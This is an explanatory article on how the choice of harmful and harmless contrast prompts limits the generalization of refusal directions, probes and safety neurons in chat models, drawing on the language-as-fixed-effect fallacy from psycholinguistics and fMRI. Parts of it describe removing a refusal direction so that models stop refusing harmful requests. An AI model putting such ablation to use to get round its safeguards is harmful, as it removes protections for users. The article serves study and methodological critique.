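# How the Choice of Harmful and Harmless Prompts Limits What Safety Directions Generalize To

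## What is a safety direction, and how is it found from two sets of prompts?

A safety direction is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that researchers take to represent the harmfulness of a request, or the model's tendency to refuse it. Developers train chat models to decline some requests and answer the rest, but this training does not produce a readable rule for telling the two apart. To find out how a model distinguishes them, researchers run it on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, together called contrast prompts, and look for differences in its internal activity. Engineers use the results to build detectors for dangerous requests and to strengthen a model's refusals.

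The method depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Anything that separates the two sets can end up in the direction, and harmful prompts tend to differ from harmless ones in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness.

### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers for a token at a given layer are called its activations at that layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies two fairly small open models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.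 A direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers at once in fixed proportions, some up and some down.

A prompt has many tokens, and researchers usually read the model's activations at the last ones. In these models a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last positions can reflect the whole request. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, read the final prompt token because it summarizes the prompt just before the model starts to write. Chat models also wrap every user message in a fixed template whose closing tokens are the same whatever the user asked, so any difference between two prompts' activations at those tokens must come from the text before them.

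### The difference in means

The procedure that later studies keep returning to comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at every layer and at each closing token of the template, and averaged them within each set. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

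r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

We subtract the averages number by number, so r contains as many numbers as each activation vector. Its length, |r|, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is the distance between the two averages. r points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Dividing r by |r| gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Researchers do this to compare directions from different prompt sets, or to set the strength of an intervention separately.

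Each combination of layer and token position gives its own r. Arditi and colleagues chose one per model by testing the candidates on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless prompts. They did this for 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They dropped the harmful test prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse and the harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This is a sensible way to get a clean signal, but it also means that harm and refusal went together in all the prompts used to choose r, so the comparison alone cannot show whether r represents harm or refusal.

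To compare two directions a and b, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, or roughly 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. Zhong and Li compared a refusal direction and two directions for the model's persona with a random direction, and every cosine was below 0.045 in size. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that cosines between directions for different kinds of refusal are typically 0.4 to 0.6. These values are far above chance but also far below the 1 that identical directions would give.

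### Probes and safety neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. In the usual set-up, which *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) follows in order to test it, the researcher records the last token's activations for each prompt, labels them 1 for malicious and 0 for benign, and fits the classifier to the labels. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant, and it classifies the prompt as harmful if the result is above zero. The weights w form a direction in the same space as r. The difference in means weights each activation by the difference between its averages in the two sets, whereas training adjusts w to separate the labelled prompts as well as possible. The researcher then measures accuracy on prompts kept out of training.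 If those prompts come from the same two datasets, high accuracy shows that the probe can tell the datasets apart, but not necessarily that it recognizes harm.

Other researchers look for single units. They select a safety neuron because it responds differently to the two sets of prompts, or because changing it changes whether the model refuses. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer (the part that processes every token separately), record each neuron's strongest response anywhere in the prompt, and train one linear probe per layer on these values. They keep the neurons whose weights are positive and unusually large for their layer. Joad and colleagues rank units more directly, by how much more often each one fires on harmful prompts that the model refuses than on benign prompts that it answers. Their units are features from a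 sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Some methods look for safety neurons or parameters without contrasting two sets of prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, contrast activations while the model generates text, and could restore 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of the neurons. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, point out that this approach needs a pair of models, one with safety training and one without. Their own method uses no harmless prompts and instead estimates how strongly each parameter affects a safety score on harmful ones. Both methods avoid the problem of a badly chosen harmless set, but they still rank neurons or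 parameters by what happens on particular prompts.

### Steering and removal tests

A difference between two averages shows only a correlation. A model's activations might differ on harmful prompts without that difference affecting how it answers. Researchers therefore test the direction by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes and checking whether the behaviour follows. When Arditi and colleagues added r while their models answered 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. One model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that such information could be dangerous. If adding the direction causes a model to refuse harmless prompts, the direction is sufficient for refusal, at least on prompts like those. Any large enough change to the activations might disrupt a model's behaviour, so Son and colleagues also steered with random directions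 of unit length to check that the effect was specific to the direction they had found.

The opposite test is a removal test, in which researchers delete a direction or a neuron and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If it refuses far less often, as Arditi and colleagues found on a separate set of 100 harmful instructions, then refusal depended on the deleted part. Together, the two tests support a causal claim that neither averages nor probes can support alone. Joad and colleagues interpret the tests more cautiously, as evidence that a direction is relevant to refusal but not as proof that refusal operates through it. A direction can also pass both tests and still contain much that is unrelated to harm, as the example below shows.

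### The prompts in use

A handful of public datasets supply most of the material.

- AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, by Qi and colleagues' description.
- Alpaca is a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write them, starting from 175 examples by people, in order to train a small model cheaply.
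- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, is a standard framework for testing automated attacks on models, with harmful requests in seven subject categories and four functional ones.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTEST*, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by minimal edits ("kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person"). All of them are questions. Its purpose is to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

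The most common pairing takes harmful prompts from AdvBench, or a similar dataset, and harmless ones from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues drew their 128 harmful training prompts from AdvBench and two similar collections, and their harmless ones from Alpaca. In June 2026, Zhong and Li used 450 prompts from each of AdvBench and Alpaca. In November 2026, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used the same two datasets to check that its direction controlled refusal. Joad and colleagues averaged over only 32 prompts per class, the same number as in the public code of Arditi and colleagues. Behrouzi and colleagues paired three collections of harmful prompts with Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning problems.

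AdvBench and Alpaca were not designed to be compared with each other. In the samples that Arditi and colleagues print, the harmful prompts concern break-ins, assault, phishing, computer viruses and cheating in exams, while the harmless prompts concern the syntax of a sentence, the benefits of college and how much sleep a person needs. The averages over the two sets will reflect this difference in topic as well as the difference in harmfulness.

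### A worked example

Suppose a model had only three activations. The first rises when a prompt is harmful, the second when it is about weapons, and the third when it is worded as a command. A researcher compares harmful commands about weapons with harmless questions about cooking. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Prompt | Harm | Weapons | Imperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a plan for smuggling guns across a border. | 3 | 6 | 5 |
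| Tell me how to get a knife past airport security. | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Harmful average** | **3** | **5** | **5** |
| Which knife is best for slicing tomatoes? | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| How long should rice boil? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Harmless average** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The difference in means is r = (3, 5, 5) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, 4, 4). Its length is √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6, so dividing r by its length gives the unit vector (0.33, 0.67, 0.67). A pure harm direction would be (1, 0, 0), and its cosine similarity with r is 0.33. The topic and wording components of this safety direction are each twice as large as the harm component.

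The direction r can misclassify new prompts. Multiplying each of a prompt's activations by the matching entry of the unit-length r and adding the products gives the prompt a score. The harmful average scores 7.67 and the harmless average 1.67, so the midpoint between them is 4.67. The harmless command "Describe how a museum cleans old swords", with activations (1, 5, 5), scores 7.0, which is above the midpoint and so counts as harmful. "How can I slip a sedative into a guest's soup?" has activations (3, 1, 1) and counts as harmless because it scores only 2.33.

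A probe would do no better, because one that used only the third number and classified every prompt above 3 as harmful would sort all four original prompts correctly without using harm at all. Ranking single units by the gap between the two sets would put the weapons unit and the wording unit (each with a gap of 4) above the harm unit (a gap of 2).

Steering would not reveal the mistake either. Adding r to the rice question's activations gives (1, 0, 1) + (2, 4, 4) = (3, 4, 5), the same activations as the request about airport security. If the model refuses whenever the harm number exceeds 2, it will now refuse to say how long rice should boil. The researcher will correctly report that r controls refusal, even though two of the three changes had no part in the effect. A removal test can mislead in the same way, because removing a mixed direction also removes part of the harm signal.

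Adding more prompts of the same kind does not help either. Going from 32 prompts per class to 450 averages out the quirks of individual prompts, but not what all the prompts in a set have in common, so the estimate converges on (2, 4, 4).

Changing the harmless set does help, even with the same formula and harmful prompts. The researcher could replace the cooking questions with "Write a plan for displaying antique guns in a museum", at (1, 6, 5), and "Tell me how to pack a kitchen knife in checked luggage", at (1, 4, 5). Each new prompt matches one of the harmful prompts in everything except harm. The harmless average becomes (1, 5, 5), so r = (3, 5, 5) − (1, 5, 5) = (2, 0, 0). Scaled to unit length, this is the pure harm direction. The sword prompt now scores 1 and the sedative prompt 3, each on the correct side of the new midpoint of 2.

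The example exaggerates the role of wording. Four of the five harmless Alpaca prompts that Arditi and colleagues print are commands, much like the harmful ones, so in that pairing topic is more likely than wording to be confused with harm. Some researchers have matched their prompts from the start. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had a model write 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions in pairs that share a verb, such as constructing a false narrative and constructing a bridge. The two sets averaged 14.0 and 13.8 tokens. They wanted any separation inside the model under study to come from harm and not from format or length, but the paired questions can still differ in topic. Son and colleagues used 213 sets of prompts in which each refused request has a control with the same topic and format.

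Even perfectly matched pairs don't establish whether r applies to other topics. Both pairs in the example are about weapons, and the example assumes that one number represents harm whatever the topic. Real activations have no such labels. Harm may shift them one way in a request about weapons and another way in a request about fraud, and no number of matched pairs about weapons would reveal the difference. A researcher who computes r from a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, and finds that it controls refusals on similar ones, still doesn't know which other prompts it applies to.

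## Why can a result that holds for the words tested fail for words of that kind?

Psychologists who study language faced this problem decades before researchers compared a chat model's activations on two sets of prompts. In a typical experiment, people respond to a few dozen words of two kinds, say nouns and verbs, and the researcher compares the average responses. The researcher wants to learn about nouns and verbs in general, but the experiment includes only a small sample of each, and the words in it have their own peculiarities, as the prompts in AdvBench and Alpaca do.

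In 1964 the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman objected that researchers were drawing conclusions about language from statistics that covered only the words they had used. Herbert Clark developed the objection in 1973 and named the error the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Meuffels and van den Bergh (2005) recall that Clark thought "almost everyone" in language research had committed it.

### Two researchers with opposite results

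*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment of Coleman's that Clark used to illustrate the problem. Two researchers study how well people perform some task with words, such as typing them. One expects people to do better with nouns, the other with verbs. Both are wrong, because there is no difference across all English nouns and verbs. The first researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, gives the same words to all her participants, and finds that they do significantly better with the nouns. The second picks other words at random and finds that people do significantly better with the verbs.

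A result is usually called statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time when no real difference exists. Researchers testing for a difference that does not exist should therefore get a false positive about one time in twenty. The two researchers run a much higher risk because their calculation accounts for chance in who took part but not in which words they picked.

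Words vary a good deal in how hard they are to type. If the first researcher's nouns happen to be a little shorter than her verbs, nearly everyone she tests will type the nouns faster. The difference is real for those words, so testing more people will only make it look more certain. Another laboratory using her word list will probably find it again, but neither step tests the nouns she left out.

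Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. A standard analysis supports only the first title, though most researchers would choose the second.

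### Fixed and random effects

The fallacy is named after the statistical distinction between fixed and random effects. A factor is a fixed effect if the conclusion covers only the values tested, and a random effect if those values represent a larger population that the conclusion should also cover. In the noun and verb experiment, the kind of word is a fixed effect because the researcher wants to compare only nouns and verbs. The participants are a random effect because the conclusion should apply to people beyond those tested. The individual words should be a random effect for the same reason, and the fallacy is to analyse them as fixed.

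Meuffels and van den Bergh explain the distinction between fixed and random factors with a school experiment. One class learns to write by a new method under teacher A, and another learns by the old method under teacher B. If the first class does better, the reason may be the method, or A may simply be the better teacher. The remedy is to have several teachers, perhaps 5, 10 or 20, use each method and to treat the teachers as a random factor. A researcher studying whether inspiring teachers get better results would instead treat the type of teacher as fixed.

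Westfall and colleagues treat stimuli (whatever participants respond to, such as words or faces) as "random" if others could have served the purpose just as well, even if the researcher chose them carefully rather than by lot. A study of single-digit numbers that uses all ten digits has no larger population to generalize to, so its stimuli are fixed. Baguley (2012), in *Stimuli as fixed effect fallacy*, adds other exceptions. Mass-produced chocolate bars of one brand may be so alike that their differences don't matter, and a single stimulus can be enough to refute a claim that something is always true.

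By this criterion, the contrast prompts in the previous section are usually random, because a researcher who calls a direction "the refusal direction" means it to apply to requests that nobody has written yet. A developer who only wanted to block the requests in AdvBench could treat the prompts as fixed.

### F1, F2 and min F′

Clark also proposed a test that builds on the F ratio, which divides the variation between conditions by the variation expected from chance. The ratio is usually near 1 when there is no real difference between conditions, and a large value is evidence that there is one.

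Psycholinguists compute two such ratios. For F1, the test by participants, they average each person's responses over the words in each condition, then compare the gap between conditions with how much that gap varies from person to person. For F2, the test by items, they average the responses to each word over all the people, then compare the gap between conditions with how much these averages vary among words in the same condition. F1 supports conclusions about new people responding to the same words, and F2 supports conclusions about the same people responding to new words. Researchers normally want to generalize to both new people and new words.

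Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, constructed a small data set that helps in following the arithmetic. Eight people respond to eight words, with four of the words in each of two timing conditions. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, report its mean squares, which measure how much variation comes from each part of the design.

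| Source of variation | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Gap between the two conditions | 8,032.6 |
| Differences between people in the size of that gap | 1,083.8 |
| Differences between words in the same condition | 3,695.7 |
| Remaining variation | 100.2 |

The two ratios are

F1 = 8,032.6 / 1,083.8 = 7.41

F2 = 8,032.6 / 3,695.7 = 2.17

With so few people and words, F1 has to exceed 5.59 to be significant at the 5% level, and F2 has to exceed 5.99. A researcher who reported only F1 would therefore announce an effect. Clark's min F′ combines the two ratios:

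min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2) = (7.41 × 2.17) / (7.41 + 2.17) = 1.68

This is the same as dividing 8,032.6 by the sum of 1,083.8 and 3,695.7, so the test allows for chance differences between people and between words together. Its threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of chance variation. With n1 and n2 as the degrees of freedom behind F1 and F2 (here 7 and 6), the formula is

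df = (F1 + F2)² / (F1²/n2 + F2²/n1)

It gives 9 for this example, and Raaijmakers and colleagues corrected their own figure to 9 in 2006. With this value, the threshold is 5.12, far above 1.68.

Min F′ is so named because it is the lowest possible value of a fuller statistic, F′. F′ also adds the remaining variation of 100.2 to the numerator, which here raises the result only to 1.70. Min F′ has the advantage that a reader can compute it from the F1 and F2 in a published paper.

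F1 and F2 can both be significant when min F′ is not. If both are 7, each exceeds its threshold in an experiment of this size, but min F′ is 3.5, which is below its threshold. Something close to this happened in a published study of grammar that Schuurman (2011) reworks in seminar slides. Participants read sentences, did an unrelated task, and then judged whether sentences were grammatical. Some of the sentences they judged repeated earlier ones exactly, while others shared only their structure. The effect of this difference was significant by F1 and nearly significant by F2, but min F′ gave p = 0.195.

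### How often the tests go wrong

Researchers can measure a test's false positive rate by simulating many experiments with no real effect and counting the significant results. Forster and Dickinson (1976) did this in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, using Monte Carlo simulation, which generates data from random numbers. In extreme cases, the error rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate. If the intended rate is 5%, at least half of the experiments with no real effect would produce a false positive.

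Baayen and colleagues simulated less extreme conditions, with 1,000 experiments of each size and an intended rate of 5%.

| Test | 8 people, 8 words | 20 people, 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | 31.0% | 23.8% |
| F2 alone | 8.1% | 10.2% |
| F1 and F2 both significant | 7.9% | 9.9% |
| F′ | 5.5% | 5.2% |

F1 does worst because it leaves out the differences between words. Requiring both tests to be significant helps a lot, but in the larger experiment it still gives nearly twice as many false positives as intended. Forster and Dickinson had already found that this rule does not hold the error rate down. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, found that the rule does worse the more an effect varies from person to person and from word to word.

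### The dispute over Clark's remedy

Clark's test met with more resistance than his diagnosis. In their 1976 comments, Wike and Church preferred to run two separate analyses, one treating people as random and the other treating words as random, and to judge the results together. The journal that had published Clark's paper printed a ten-page *Discussion of Wike and Church's comments* (1976).

Critics complained that min F′ missed real effects, and Forster and Dickinson's simulations partly support this. When words differ little, or when people hardly differ in how they respond to the treatment, both F′ and min F′ are very conservative, producing fewer false positives than intended and missing more real differences. Forster and Dickinson suggested testing for these kinds of variation first and choosing the main test accordingly. According to Barr and colleagues, the *Journal of Memory and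 Language* once expected papers to report min F′ but never required it to be significant. The usual rule was still that F1 and F2 should both be significant, which the simulations had shown to be too lenient.

Raaijmakers and colleagues agreed in 1999 that this rule was biased, but argued that the right test depends on the design. Clark's reasoning assumes that the words in each condition are independent random draws. Researchers often match them instead, pairing each word with another of the same length and frequency. Or they counterbalance the words, so that each one appears in one condition for some participants and in the other for the rest. A hard word then slows responses equally in both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out. In Schuurman's summary of the argument, F1 suffices after careful matching or counterbalancing, and researchers should compute min F′ if they cannot match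 the words or are unsure how well they matched them.

Baayen and colleagues simulated a counterbalanced design, with twelve words in three lists that rotated across the conditions. F1 gave false positives 5.2% of the time, about as often as intended, which supports Raaijmakers and colleagues. But in these simulations the treatment had the same effect on every word. Counterbalancing controls for how hard each word is, but not for how much the treatment affects it. In *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers (2003) considered the case in which only some of the items show the effect. The average effect then depends on how many of those items the researcher happened to include.

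Baguley raises a different doubt, that if researchers restrict the words they sample from to reduce variation, their results generalize only to the restricted set. This seems right, and it applies directly to contrast prompts. Researchers cannot counterbalance a request by making it harmful in half the runs and harmless in the rest, so matched pairs are the nearest substitute. The matched pairs about weapons in the worked example above are such a restricted set.

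### Crossed random effects

Clark also pointed out that researchers can avoid the problem by giving each participant a different random sample of words. Differences between words then become part of the differences between participants, and F1 is valid. Baayen and colleagues note that an analysis by participants is done the same way whether or not everyone saw the same words, although it is correct only if they saw different words.

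For experiments in which everyone sees the same words, researchers can now fit one model to all the responses without averaging first. It is a mixed-effects model, meaning that it contains both fixed and random effects. The random effects are crossed if participants and words combine freely, so that one person responds to many words and one word gets responses from many people. (Pupils in schools are nested instead, because each pupil belongs to only one school.)

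Baayen and colleagues illustrate the model with invented response times for three people and three words. Each word follows another word after a long or a short delay. One response, by the first person to the first word after the short delay, breaks down like this:

| Part of the response | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Average response after the long delay | 522.2 |
| Average effect of the short delay | −19.0 |
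| This person is faster than average | −26.2 |
| The short delay helps this person less than average | +11.0 |
| This word is easier than average | −28.3 |
| Random error | +15.4 |
| **Total** | **475.1** |

The first two lines are fixed effects. The adjustments for this person's speed and this word's difficulty are random intercepts, which raise or lower all of one person's responses or all responses to one word. The 11-millisecond adjustment is a random slope, because it changes the size of the effect itself. Generalizing depends more on how widely these adjustments vary across people and words than on their individual values, so the model estimates their variances along with the average effect. If the words vary a lot and there are few of them, the estimate of the average effect is less certain.

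In Baayen and colleagues' simulations with 20 people and 40 words, the mixed model gave false positives 5.5% of the time, and 5.2% when they deleted a fifth of the data. With only 8 people and 8 words, the simplest version of its significance test gave 8.8%, so that test needs more care in small experiments. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, made the same case to social psychologists, whose experiments often use photographs of a few people to represent an entire ethnic group.

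### How much the test statistic grows

A short derivation shows that an analysis can go badly wrong when it leaves out the stimuli. Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pet-food maker who records 56 meals and finds that cats eat more of one recipe than of another. Only seven cats ate all the meals, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 56 different cats. Similarly, 64 people who each respond to 16 words produce 1,024 responses, but those responses still cover only 16 words.

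Suppose n people each respond once to the same m stimuli, half of them in each of two categories. The researcher estimates d, which is half the gap between the two category averages. (Using half the gap simplifies the algebra and does not affect the test, because the uncertainty halves too.) The estimate would vary from one run of the experiment to another, with new people and new stimuli, for three reasons:

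- People differ in the size of their own half-gap, with variance P. Averaging over n people reduces this to P/n.
- Stimuli in the same category differ in the responses they evoke, with variance S. Averaging over m stimuli reduces this to S/m.
- Single responses contain random error, with variance E. Averaging over all nm responses reduces this to E/(nm).

Adding the three terms over a common denominator gives

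true variance of d = (E + mP + nS) / (nm)

In a model with no term for stimuli, the differences between them end up in the random error, as if every response came from a fresh stimulus. S then shrinks to S/(nm) instead of S/m, and the researcher reports

reported variance of d = (E + mP + S) / (nm)

The test statistic is d divided by the square root of its variance. Leaving out the stimuli therefore multiplies it by

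√[(E + mP + nS) / (E + mP + S)]

Westfall and colleagues give this as the approximate inflation in simple designs, and note that the exact expression depends on the design. With n = 64 people, m = 16 stimuli, E = 10, P = 1 and S = 1, the numerator is 10 + 16 + 64 = 90 and the denominator is 10 + 16 + 1 = 27, so the inflation factor is the square root of 90/27, or about 1.8. If the researcher first averages each person's responses, as in an F1 test, S drops out of the denominator and the factor rises to 1.86.

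A researcher using the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 would then find an effect whenever the correct statistic exceeded about 1.07, which happens by chance in 28% of experiments. The next table repeats the calculation for larger experiments with the same E, P and S.

| People | Stimuli | Inflation | False positives at an intended 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 1.83 | 28% |
| 640 | 16 | 4.97 | 69% |
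| 64 | 160 | 1.17 | 9% |
| 640 | 160 | 2.18 | 37% |

Adding people makes the error worse, because the reported uncertainty keeps shrinking while the chance effect of the researcher's choice of stimuli stays the same. With enough people, almost every such experiment would find a significant difference between nouns and verbs, half favouring nouns and half favouring verbs. The two researchers in the thought experiment are in this position.

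The formula also shows why more participants cannot make up for too few stimuli. As n grows, the true variance of d falls towards S/m but never below it. In the example, the correct standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.30 with 64 people and would still be 0.25 with a million. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) found in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* that the chance of detecting a real effect usually reaches a ceiling as participants increase, and that this ceiling may be low when there are few stimuli.

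### The brain-imaging reanalysis

The closest precedent for work on safety directions is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers show people two sets of stimuli and look for brain regions whose activity differs between them, much as safety researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In 2017 Westfall and colleagues judged that 63 of the 100 fMRI experiments they surveyed should have treated their stimuli as random. They knew of no earlier fMRI study, apart from work on methods, that had modelled participants and stimuli as crossed random effects.

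They then reanalysed public data. The fMRI signal at any moment mixes responses to several stimuli, so they could not use standard mixed-model software and instead fitted a Bayesian model with a separate effect for each stimulus. They first tested the amygdala, which hundreds of studies had linked to emotion, often with fewer than ten stimuli per condition. In this data set, 111 people saw ten angry faces, ten fearful faces and three simple shapes. Each comparison gives a z value, the estimated difference divided by its uncertainty.

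| Comparison in the amygdala | z, stimuli ignored | z, stimuli random |
|---|---|---|
| Faces against shapes | 26 | 2.8 |
| Angry against fearful faces | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The estimated differences hardly changed, but there was more uncertainty about how far they would hold for other faces and shapes. There is still reasonable evidence that the amygdala responds more to faces than to shapes. However, the choice of faces could easily have produced the difference between angry and fearful faces by chance.

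Of 100 regions covering the whole brain, 59 passed a threshold of z = 3 for faces against shapes in the usual analysis, but only 2 did when the analysis treated the stimuli as random. For angry against fearful faces, the count fell from 27 to none. Some of this drop may come from the order of the faces. Westfall and colleagues point out that in many of these data sets everyone saw the stimuli in the same order, so an effect of position in the sequence would look like an effect of the particular face. Median reductions ranged from 12% to 83% across the data sets they examined.

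The fusiform face area, a visual area known for responding to faces, had the strongest result in the usual analysis (z = 31). The result was no longer significant once the analysis treated the stimuli as a random sample, because the area responds very differently to different faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one region responds to four faces at levels 5, 6, 5 and 6, and another at levels 2, 14, 4 and 12. Both respond to shapes at level 3. The second region has the larger average gap between faces and shapes (5 against 2.5), but its average for faces depends heavily on which four faces the researcher chose. Its standard error from the faces alone is 2.9, against 0.3 for the first region. Dividing the gap by the error gives 1.7 for the second region and 8.7 for the first.

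So the face area lost statistical significance because it is so sensitive to individual faces, which doesn't suggest that it has little to do with faces. The same caution applies to ranking neurons by how differently they respond to two sets of prompts. A few prompts may account for a neuron's large average gap, and a neuron that fails a strict test may still play an important role in processing harmful requests, but a role that varies between requests.

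If the choice of stimuli causes the inflation, the inflation should almost disappear in experiments with very many stimuli. Westfall and colleagues tested this with a task in which people alternated between solving arithmetic problems and listening to stories. The problems came from a pool of more than 7,000, and the software picked them to suit each person's performance. Nearly everyone heard the same six stories. When the researchers treated the stimuli as random, the average size of z across the brain fell by 4% for arithmetic (from 8.47 to 8.12) and by 45% for the stories (from 4.83 to 2.67). The comparison between the two fell by 57%, because it includes the uncertainty about the stories.

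In a smaller experiment, where 11 participants each saw 60 of 120 neutral or unpleasant pictures, the average fell only from 2.77 to 2.30. In simulations with 16 to 64 people and 16 to 64 stimuli, the usual analysis produced false positives in up to 65% of experiments when the intended rate was 5%. Bürki, Frossard and Renaud (2018) found the same weakness in studies that record electrical brain responses (*Accounting for stimulus and participant effects in Event-related potential analyses*). F1 gave far too many false positives in those studies, while a version of Clark's F′ kept the rate close to 5%.

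## Where does the same mistake arise when the subject is a language model?

A study of safety directions is structured much like an experiment on nouns and verbs. Models correspond to participants, prompts to words, and harmful and harmless requests to the two word classes. The researcher records activations or refusals instead of response times. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares one model answering 40 prompts in a session to one person reading 40 sentences.

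The "participants" may be models from different companies, or copies of one model trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many studies of safety directions use only one or two models. With one model, there are no participants to average over, as there are in an F1 test, so results differ only between prompts. An ordinary error bar therefore already treats the prompts as a sample, much as an F2 test treats the words. Miller (2024) makes this assumption explicit in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by imagining that test questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. If a probe classifies 90% of 400 prompts correctly, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points.

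The variance formula from the previous section shows what is missing. With n = 1 it becomes

true variance of d = P + (S + E)/m

The spread among prompts gives an estimate of (S + E)/m, but no amount of data from one model gives an estimate of P, which is now the variance between models. With the invented values used earlier (E = 10, P = 1, S = 1), using 900 prompts reduces (S + E)/m to about 0.01 but leaves P at 1.

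Models are also less independent of one another than people are. Many learned from overlapping text, and developers often build several chat models on the same base model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) warns that neither separate models nor different characters simulated on one model count as independent. It also notes that models have an advantage over human participants, because a researcher can clear a model's context between prompts so that earlier prompts do not affect later ones.

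### The GPT-4 experiments

An error bar over test items can mislead even when the items are a random sample. In 2024, Ball and colleagues applied Clark's argument to large language models. They had GPT-4 count how often a word appears in a list, find the largest or the median number, sort, and multiply, all simple tasks with one correct answer. For the list tasks, software generated a new random list for every trial. The researchers ran 500 trials in most conditions and collected about 37,000 responses.

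In the basic counting task, each item in the list was equally likely to be "mango" or "peach", and the prompt asked how many times "mango" appeared. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, replacing the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", making "mango" 70% likely, or rewording the prompt so that the list came before the question.

| Items in the list | Original | Other words | 70% "mango" | List first |
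|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

Accuracy on 15-item lists was 61.2%, with a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points, yet putting the list first raised accuracy by 27 points. The margin is correct for new random lists with the same wording but doesn't account for other wordings, so Ball and colleagues regard it as only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

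GPT-4's accuracy was just as erratic on the other tasks. It sorted lists of 21 numbers correctly 88% of the time, but only 15% when each number had a person's name attached. Adding names to lists of the same length raised its accuracy at finding the median from 36% to 66%. GPT-4 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number correctly in 80% of trials, but in 69% when the two-digit number came first.

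Some of these changes alter the task. Making "mango" more common in a list of 15 raises the average correct count from 7.5 to 10.5, and GPT-4 tended to undercount. Rewording the question is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the task. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on its scores. A researcher who tries only one wording can't tell how much other wordings would change the result. Ball and colleagues suggest generating rewordings automatically and using the variance between them to widen the margin of error.

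In research on safety directions, the same mistake can arise from how researchers count prompts, compute the direction, and count a model's answers, and from how many models they test.

### Prompts from one template or dataset

Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, such as "Write a beginner's guide to …", and makes 500 prompts by completing each template with 50 different crimes. If the model's activations depend mostly on the template, the 500 prompts provide little more evidence than ten would.

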